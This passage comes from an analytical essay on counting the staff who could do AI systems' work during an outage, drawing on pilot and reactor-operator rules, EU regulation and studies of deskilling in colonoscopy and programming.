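The first row shows a problem for small teams. If each of the three fraud reviewers passes one test, the insurer has learned very little about their ability to review fraud cases. To learn more, it would need to give each of them many more cases over several months. The bounds also assume the tests are independent. Twenty cases given to one reviewer provide good evidence about her, but not about her colleagues.

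Anyone who fails a spot test should leave the count until they pass a retest, just as a reactor operator who fails leaves licensed duties. If both failures among the 20 tests came from people who are current only in payments, the insurer's reported coverage would fall from 67% to 50%. The lower bound on the pass rate shows how much to trust the count of people who have not had a recent spot test. The insurer should report it beside coverage instead of multiplying the two, because a pass rate across all departments may not apply to the weakest one.

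A pass mark for fraud review has to take account of false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected every payment would catch every fraud. Gan and Gan therefore use a standard measure of how well someone tells errors from acceptable work:

sensitivity = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good cases wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. A reviewer who catches half of all frauds and wrongly flags 5% of genuine payments has a sensitivity of about 1.64. With the same sensitivity, she could catch 79% of frauds if the insurer let her wrongly flag 20% of genuine payments. An insurer that can tolerate more delayed payments during an outage can therefore catch more fraud without training anyone. It should set the false-alarm rate before testing reviewers, because the rate affects who passes.

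The insurer needs many cases to measure sensitivity well. Gan and Gan put the standard error, or typical sampling error, at about 0.25 for a test with 100 errors and 100 good cases. In their example, a test of that size can easily distinguish a team that catches half the errors from one that catches 90%, but it cannot detect the loss of skill from one period to the next. To detect that loss, the insurer would have to pool results across people or compare tests further apart in time.

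Hospitals have produced some evidence of this kind. Gan and Gan cite a study of several colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study could not separate lost skill from changes in patients or effort. According to Bauer, other researchers have disputed that the AI caused the fall, and the paper carries a correction. The centres could detect the fall only because they had results from procedures done without the AI.

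Testing individuals does not show whether a department can work as a whole. To test that, the insurer could have a full team process the previous day's cases manually from start to finish. This would also reveal expired passwords, missing forms and steps that only one person remembers.

### What do existing rules require?

According to Gan and Gan's summary, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* says organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, has the same wording.

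Article 26 does not set a number of overseers or require them to show that they can work without the AI. Someone could be competent to notice that a claims system is behaving oddly but unable to decide 25 claims a day in its place. Yet the article requires an organisation to suspend a system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create certain serious risks. The law can therefore require an organisation to switch off its AI without first requiring it to have people who can take over.

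These duties do not yet apply. Shelby reports that EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to delay the main high-risk obligations until December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Financial firms already have stricter duties to keep their services running. UK firms must show that they can stay within their impact tolerances in severe but plausible disruptions. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave its supplier without disrupting its business, and must document, test and periodically review its exit plans. It can plan to move the service to another supplier or bring it back in-house, so a bank could plan to replace one company's AI with another's without involving anyone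 who can do the work by hand.

The detailed standards under DORA, available on EUR-Lex, require firms' continuity tests to include procedures to check that staff can respond adequately. Firms must also consider "the non-availability of a critical number of staff" in their recovery plans, but the standards don't set that number, leaving firms to work it out.

They also require central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, to be able to recover their critical functions within two hours. If such a firm relied on people as its fallback, it could count only staff who were already current, because someone who needed 40 supervised hours before returning could not help meet that deadline.

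None of these rules requires a count of the people who could do the AI's work. A firm could probably pass a continuity test with its best team on duty and still not know how many others could relieve that team the next day. But much of the information for the count is already in the lists of critical functions, the tolerances and the test results, so a financial firm would mainly have to add individual practice records and remove double counting.

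### Would firms keep enough people without a rule?

Economic models suggest firms may let the number of staff who can take over shrink as their AI improves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that can keep workers involved in tasks the AI does better. This reduces output somewhat now but preserves the workers' skill for when the AI fails. As failures become rarer, that skill is worth less to the firm, so it involves the workers less.

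Gan and Gan get a similar result for people who check work alongside an automated checker. In their simulation, which does not describe any real firm, an organisation with a weak checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75% when it first fails. An organisation with a strong checker catches 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped giving its staff routine practice.

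The organisation in that simulation deliberately lets its staff's skill decline, even though it bears the full cost of its errors, because outages are so rare that maintaining the skill costs more than it saves. Requiring it to catch at least half of all errors during any outage would raise its costs by about 15%. With the weak checker, the requirement would cost nothing extra, because the organisation already keeps enough skill. A coverage rule would therefore cost most at firms with the best AI, which are also the least likely to keep enough people voluntarily.

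### Has anyone proposed such a count?

The closest published proposal is also from Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They suggest borrowing three parts of the reactor operators' rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic test without the AI, and a supervised return for reviewers who fall below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors the organisation needs to catch, not on hours worked. They measure the skill available for one checking task and warn against using headcount as a substitute, so they do not add up staff across departments or address cases where one person is the backup for two departments.

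Shelby argues that human oversight counts only if the manual process has staff who can still work without the AI and who practise often enough. Otherwise he calls the fallback "fictional". In one of his examples, a firm's AI assistant answers customers while a staffed contact centre stands by. Managers might gradually cut the contact centre until it could no longer take all the calls. Shelby wants firms to rehearse switching to the manual process, but he gives no formula for how many people are enough. A quarterly coverage figure would show the decline between rehearsals.

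*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) presents a protocol from the bank Santander's AI research lab for scoring each role before a firm decides whether to automate it. The protocol's form has 40 fields, including training time and tolerable downtime, but it records manual backup only as "true" or "false", so an insurer with 67% coverage and one with 150% could both enter "true". The form also records how many employees are in the role, but the protocol uses that number to estimate the social cost of replacing them. The protocol also gives a warning when AI does 80% or more of a process, measured by working time, unless regulation requires human involvement in at least one step. The lab has not yet published results showing that its scores predict real failures.

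Insurers could provide an outside check. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, considers professional firms that promise to pay clients if an AI error gets through. The promise costs less for a firm whose staff still catch such errors, so offering it can show clients that the staff are capable. In his model, an insurer that audits training logs, drills and staffing rosters widens the range of jobs for which clients can tell capable firms from the rest, while one that only backs more promises, without inspecting the firms, does not.

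An auditor would need much the same records to calculate coverage. Bauer's argument is theoretical, and his consultancy might benefit if such audits became common. He also finds that if clients see enough of the audit results, for example in tender documents, they can judge the firms directly and no longer need the liability pledge. A coverage figure checked by an outside auditor might therefore be useful to clients even without a pledge.

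## Where does the comparison with pilots and reactor operators fail?

The comparison fails worst on scale. Two pilots can fly an airliner without its autopilot, but no staff of ordinary size could do everything a large AI system does. Most employers also lack an outside regulator that could remove unqualified people from the work, and some may soon have no beginners to train. Other differences, such as how often the work changes and how hard it is to grade, make the aviation and nuclear rules harder, but not impossible, to copy.

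### Does a certificate go out of date?

A pilot's qualification stays useful for years because aircraft types change slowly. The work AI does can change every few months, as suppliers release new models and managers hand over more tasks, so a certificate issued in January may cover a process that no longer exists in June.

People's own jobs change too. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 took part both times. They propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI, judging what it produces and correcting it. The survey recorded how engineers saw their jobs, not what they actually did. Still, an engineer who spends most days this way gets recent practice in supervising and much less in programming.

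The best reply is that the certificate should cover how people would do the work without the AI, because that changes less often than the AI does. If the insurer in the earlier example replaces its claims model, a handler in an outage would still read the policy, check the evidence and decide what to pay. Her certificate goes out of date only when something she would rely on changes, such as the policy terms, the law or the case-file software. The insurer could retest her after each such change, much as a plant owner has to correct differences between the simulator and the real plant.

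This reply is weaker when people would have to take over something the AI built. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. Others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to extend the game without the agent. The agent users did only slightly better than the others, and did worse once the researchers adjusted for the agent users' better starting code.

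The two groups had scored about the same on a programming quiz beforehand, so a general certificate in web programming would not have shown who understood the code. The students had at most 50 minutes to build the game, and a professional who works on a program for months may know it far better than the students knew theirs. Still, people who might have to take over AI-written software probably need recent experience with that software. The nuclear rules require something roughly similar of returning operators, who must complete a plant tour and shift handovers.

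### Nobody can match the AI's output

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, was the only engineer supervising the move, which covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days. About 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, writing up to 1,300 lines a minute, while further copies looked for mistakes in each change. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

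Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Finishing by hand in 11 days would have taken about 100 such engineers (3 × 365 ÷ 11), even if that many people could have worked on the same code without getting in each other's way. By that measure, a team of five would have had 5% coverage.

But nobody needed the rewrite to be finished in 11 days. If Claude had failed halfway through, the team could have kept using the old version, and Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing its bugs one at a time. So the best answer to the problem of scale is to certify people to run a reduced service. For Bun, that might mean repairing security holes and keeping existing users' programs running, which a handful of engineers could do.

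They would also have had a head start, because Claude translated the code almost line by line. Sumner says that anyone who understood the old version can understand the new one. Engineers would find it much harder to take over a program that an AI had designed from scratch, and Bun may become less familiar as the team restructures it.

A reduced service can also grow until the staff can no longer provide it. The insurer in the earlier example needs ten people for its 250 urgent claims a day and has nine, so coverage is 90%. If the AI works so well that the insurer takes on five times as many customers, urgent claims rise to 1,250 a day and the insurer needs 50 people. Coverage then falls to 18%, although all nine handlers are as skilled as before. To prevent this, the insurer would have to train people as fast as it adds urgent work, or limit how much urgent work it accepts.

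For some functions, staff cannot provide even a useful reduced service. If an AI screens every card payment in a fraction of a second, people cannot check even one payment in a hundred before the customer loses patience. The fallback then has to be simpler software, such as a fixed limit on the size of payments, and the organisation should report that it has no human cover. Airlines accept a similar limit at cruising height, where the rules require an autopilot to hold altitude. If it fails, the crew may have to descend out of that airspace instead of flying on by hand.

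### Grading judgement

An examiner can see on a display whether a pilot has strayed from the glide path, but there is no such measure of whether a loan officer has judged an application well, and two experienced officers may reasonably disagree. The outcome does not always settle the question, because a lender learns which borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants it refused would have.

Reactor examiners also have to grade judgement, and insurers could adapt their methods. The examiners decide before the test which tasks are critical and exactly what counts as failure. An insurer could ask three senior handlers to decide each test case independently, and use only the cases on which they agree. That would make the pass mark defensible but remove the hard cases, where judgement matters most. For those, examiners could grade the handler's reasoning, for example whether she noticed that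 two documents conflicted and asked for the right evidence.

Even a good measure of skill can be unreliable for one person. An accepted measure in colonoscopy is how often a doctor finds at least one adenoma, or precancerous growth. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the Polish study mentioned earlier, covered an average of about 40 unaided procedures per doctor in each period. At that number, a doctor whose true rate is 28% could easily record anything from 14% to 42%. The researchers therefore advised caution about changes in any one doctor's results.

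Ordinary work records can't replace a test if people did the work with AI. Among Balepur's agent users, novices handed in first versions as accurate as those of students with stronger backgrounds. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of the programming practice site Codeforces, argues that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work even if one is learning from the AI and the other is using it instead of practising. Its results were consistent with the idea that performance in contests that ban AI can distinguish the two.

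Examiners have to keep AI out of the test, which is harder than keeping a pilot from secretly using an autopilot in a simulator, because anyone tested at their own desk can easily open a chatbot on their phone. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had trouble keeping AI out of the trial runs for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment at Anthropic. In the first run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers solved the problem by recruiting elsewhere and recording screens.

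### Who can take people off the work?

An airline that uses a lapsed pilot breaks the law. If an insurer counts a claims handler who failed her test as able to take over from AI, usually nobody outside the company will know or be able to object. The NRC also lets plant owners test their own operators, but it inspects the tests, collects the results and can take over the testing itself.

Self-certification is risky because real practice takes a lot of staff time. Under the recency rule described earlier, a claims handler makes 100 unaided decisions every 90 days, which takes about 16 working days a year. Testing adds another day, for a total of 17. If the insurer applied the same standard to all 20 posts in its three departments, that would take 340 working days a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs.

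That estimate assumes the 20 people have other useful work for the rest of the year, such as dealing with complaints. If the AI has left them nothing else to do, the insurer must pay 20 full salaries for a reserve it may never use. The cost of the same coverage can therefore vary more than tenfold, depending on how much other work the staff have.

Once senior managers or regulators set a target for the count, departments have a reason to meet it cheaply. For the same 340 days, the insurer could send 680 people on a half-day course and call them all certified. Less obvious methods include:

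- giving staff the easiest cases for their unaided practice;
- letting them repeat a test until they pass, and recording only the pass;
- certifying managers who would be busy running the response to an outage;
- setting a low requirement for the reduced service, so that fewer people are enough.

None of these involves outright cheating of the kind the Navy found at Charleston, and each can look reasonable on paper.

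The best safeguard against false certificates is to let an outsider choose whom to test. Suppose the insurer reports that 16 people could take over from the AI, but four of them could not do the work. If an auditor picks three of the 16 at random and the test is reliable, there is a 61% chance of picking at least one of the four. If the auditor picks six, the chance is 88%. Testing a sample is therefore enough to make false certificates risky, as long as the auditor chooses the names and runs the test with little notice.

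Banks and insurers already have regulators who could ask for such tests. Other firms would have to rely on outside auditors or their own insurers. A private auditor cannot suspend anyone, so the company's board would have to give that power to an examiner who does not report to the head of the department being tested. The board could also treat overstating the count as worse than reporting a low one, which would make it safer for managers to report honestly. All of this depends on the board wanting an accurate count, whereas an airline has to let the FAA inspect it whether or not its board wants to know.

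### Is there a simulator for office work?

In some ways an office can reproduce its work more easily than an airline or a plant owner. A flight simulator has to imitate air, weight and motion, but an insurer can replay last month's claims in its own software with the AI's recommendations hidden.

A replay is less realistic about the conditions surrounding the case. Several departments may rent the same AI model and lose it at once. Claims handlers would then work without the summaries that another department's AI normally sends them, while worried customers telephoned and the queue grew. The insurer can rehearse some of this by also removing the summaries and giving handlers more cases than they can finish. But the insurer can't rehearse failures that nobody has thought of, as Bainbridge warned about process plants.

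Automated tests sometimes give software teams a very thorough substitute for a simulator. On one version of Linux, Bun's test suite runs more than 60,000 tests containing about 1.4 million checks. The tests are written in a different language from Bun itself, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions. A person who repaired Bun without AI could use them to check the repair within hours.

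The new version of Bun passed every test before Sumner adopted it, but it still had 19 known faults that the old version did not have. The team has since fixed them all. Someone who practises against a test suite can also pass every test and still make a mistake that no test covers. Few office functions have tests as thorough as Bun's, so their tests will probably miss more.

### Where will the next qualified people come from?

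Recency rules preserve skills that people already have. Airlines and plant owners also have to keep training newcomers, because the law requires people in the cockpit and the control room. An insurer whose AI decides all the simple claims has no such reason to hire junior handlers, who used to learn on those claims.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that concerns about skill already show in entry-level hiring, which has fallen. Short training courses for programmers have also declined sharply. One school, Momentum Learning, blamed AI's effect on entry-level jobs when it closed in April 2024. The review predicts that organisations which stop hiring junior developers will have no senior ones in five to ten years, but firms may find other ways to train people. Weak demand for programmers could also explain part of the fall in hiring.

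A headcount would be slow to show that too few people are learning the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that existing data on AI in the workplace mostly show how people use skills they already have, not whether anyone is gaining new ones. An insurer that needs 20 staff with up-to-date skills and has 20, all close to retirement, would report 100% coverage. If staff stay ten years on average, it needs two replacements a year, and if training takes two years, it should have about four trainees at any time. It should therefore report the number of trainees alongside coverage.

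How those trainees learn also matters. In their main experiment, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant. That half did not finish significantly faster, and on a later test without AI they scored about four points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17% gap. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to supervise an AI that writes code.

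The assistant did less harm to people who used it to understand the work. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the test, while four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, the more curious ones might have scored better anyway.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern with many more people. Participants solved fractions, some with an AI that had been given the answers, and the researchers removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of those problems and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the AI had helped weaker participants avoid exclusion.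 A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, used a test beforehand to avoid this. The gap was smaller, with AI users solving 71% and the others 77%.

In that second experiment, people who mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the last problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well before they had the AI. Nobody earned more for a correct answer, so some participants may have stopped trying when the help disappeared. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help also did worse once it was gone. People asked more often when help cost them less, and at work it usually costs the employee nothing.

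Shen and Tamkin and Liu and colleagues all tested people straight after a single session, so their experiments cannot show a lasting loss. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes this point about the wider research and also describes more encouraging results. In one 2024 experiment, AI help improved people's work at the time and researchers detected no loss afterwards. In a study of high-school mathematics, unrestricted AI reduced what students could later do alone, but an AI tutor designed to guide them step by step largely avoided the harm.

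Training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later did better-quality work on their own than doctors who had learned without it. The study covered only six doctors and looked back at existing records, so differences between individuals could explain the result.

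The best response to the shortage of beginners is therefore to pay to train some. The insurer could reserve a share of simple claims for trainees, give them an AI that offers hints but doesn't make decisions, and require them to pass a test without it. This costs more than giving every simple claim to the AI, and a firm can drop the scheme in any bad year unless a rule requires it, as one requires two pilots in the cockpit.

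### Do experienced people lose skill when they work with AI?

The colonoscopy study is the best-known evidence that doctors' unaided performance can fall after they start using AI. In late 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The system switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors still did some procedures without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unaided procedures from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

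Other changes could still explain the drop in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. The doctors may have been busier or seen patients with fewer growths. Detection fell most at centres that had started with high rates, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures, less often than before the centres introduced it. If the AI helps at all, this suggests something besides lost skill had changed. Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, so any loss of skill probably affected the detection of less serious growths.

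*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI only in this study. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such evidence. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

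| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. Six doctors did worse than before, five did better and two were unchanged. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss in that group. The group also had many months to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden some loss.

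The two studies conflict less than they seem to. After adjustment, the Polish doctors' odds of finding a growth fell by somewhere between 11% and 47%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible range is from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A fall of 11% to 24% would fit both, although the studies counted different kinds of growth.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be a temporary dip that disappears once people work unaided again. The Polish situation is closer to an outage, because staff would lose the AI while still used to it. If the dip is temporary, a short period of supervised work like the reactor operators' 40 hours might be enough to reverse it.

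In a letter to the journal under the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the examination when AI takes over the search for growths. They think this is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. The Polish researchers replied that their study was a source of hypotheses and not a definitive result.

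### Counting people or switching off the AI

The Polish centres in effect ran a switch-off exercise for months. A headcount would have shown no change, because the same 19 experienced doctors were working before and after the AI arrived. If their skill fell, only the results of their unaided work could have shown it.

An exercise can also correct the assumptions behind a headcount. The insurer assumes each person can decide 25 claims a day, so it needs ten people for its 250 urgent claims, and its nine current handlers should manage 225. Suppose it switches off the AI for a day and they finish only 180, because the old software is slow and they keep looking things up. At 20 claims each, the nine can do 72% of the urgent work instead of 90%, and the insurer needs 13 people instead of ten.

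But a successful exercise can also mislead. Managers may choose a quiet day and put their best people on duty, and staff may postpone difficult cases until the AI is back in service. One good day would not show whether anyone could relieve that team on the second day, or how many people would resign during a month of extra work. A count of named people is a better guide to those risks.

| What the organisation wants to know | Quarterly count | Exercise with the AI off |
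|---|---|---|
| Who could take over | Everyone qualified, by name | Only the people on duty |
| Whether a second team could relieve the first | Yes | Only if it lasts several days |
| How fast and accurately people really work | An estimate from individual tests | Yes, for that day's cases |
| Whether access, forms and data are missing | Partly | Yes |
| Whether staff numbers are slowly falling | Yes | Only by comparing exercises |
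| Risk to customers | Very little | Some, if the AI does better work |

The risk to customers depends on who does the unaided work. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found a polyp in about eight more patients per hundred when they had the AI, so they could miss some patients' polyps when practising without it. Experienced doctors found about as many either way, so practising without the AI would add little risk for their patients. An insurer could limit the harm by running the AI in the background and having a supervisor review any case where its decision differed from the handler's. The supervisor would need to judge the case afresh, since the AI might be wrong.

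The insurer could start with a one-morning exercise for one team and lengthen it as people improve. If an auditor picks the team at random from everyone in the count, each exercise also tests whether the count is accurate.
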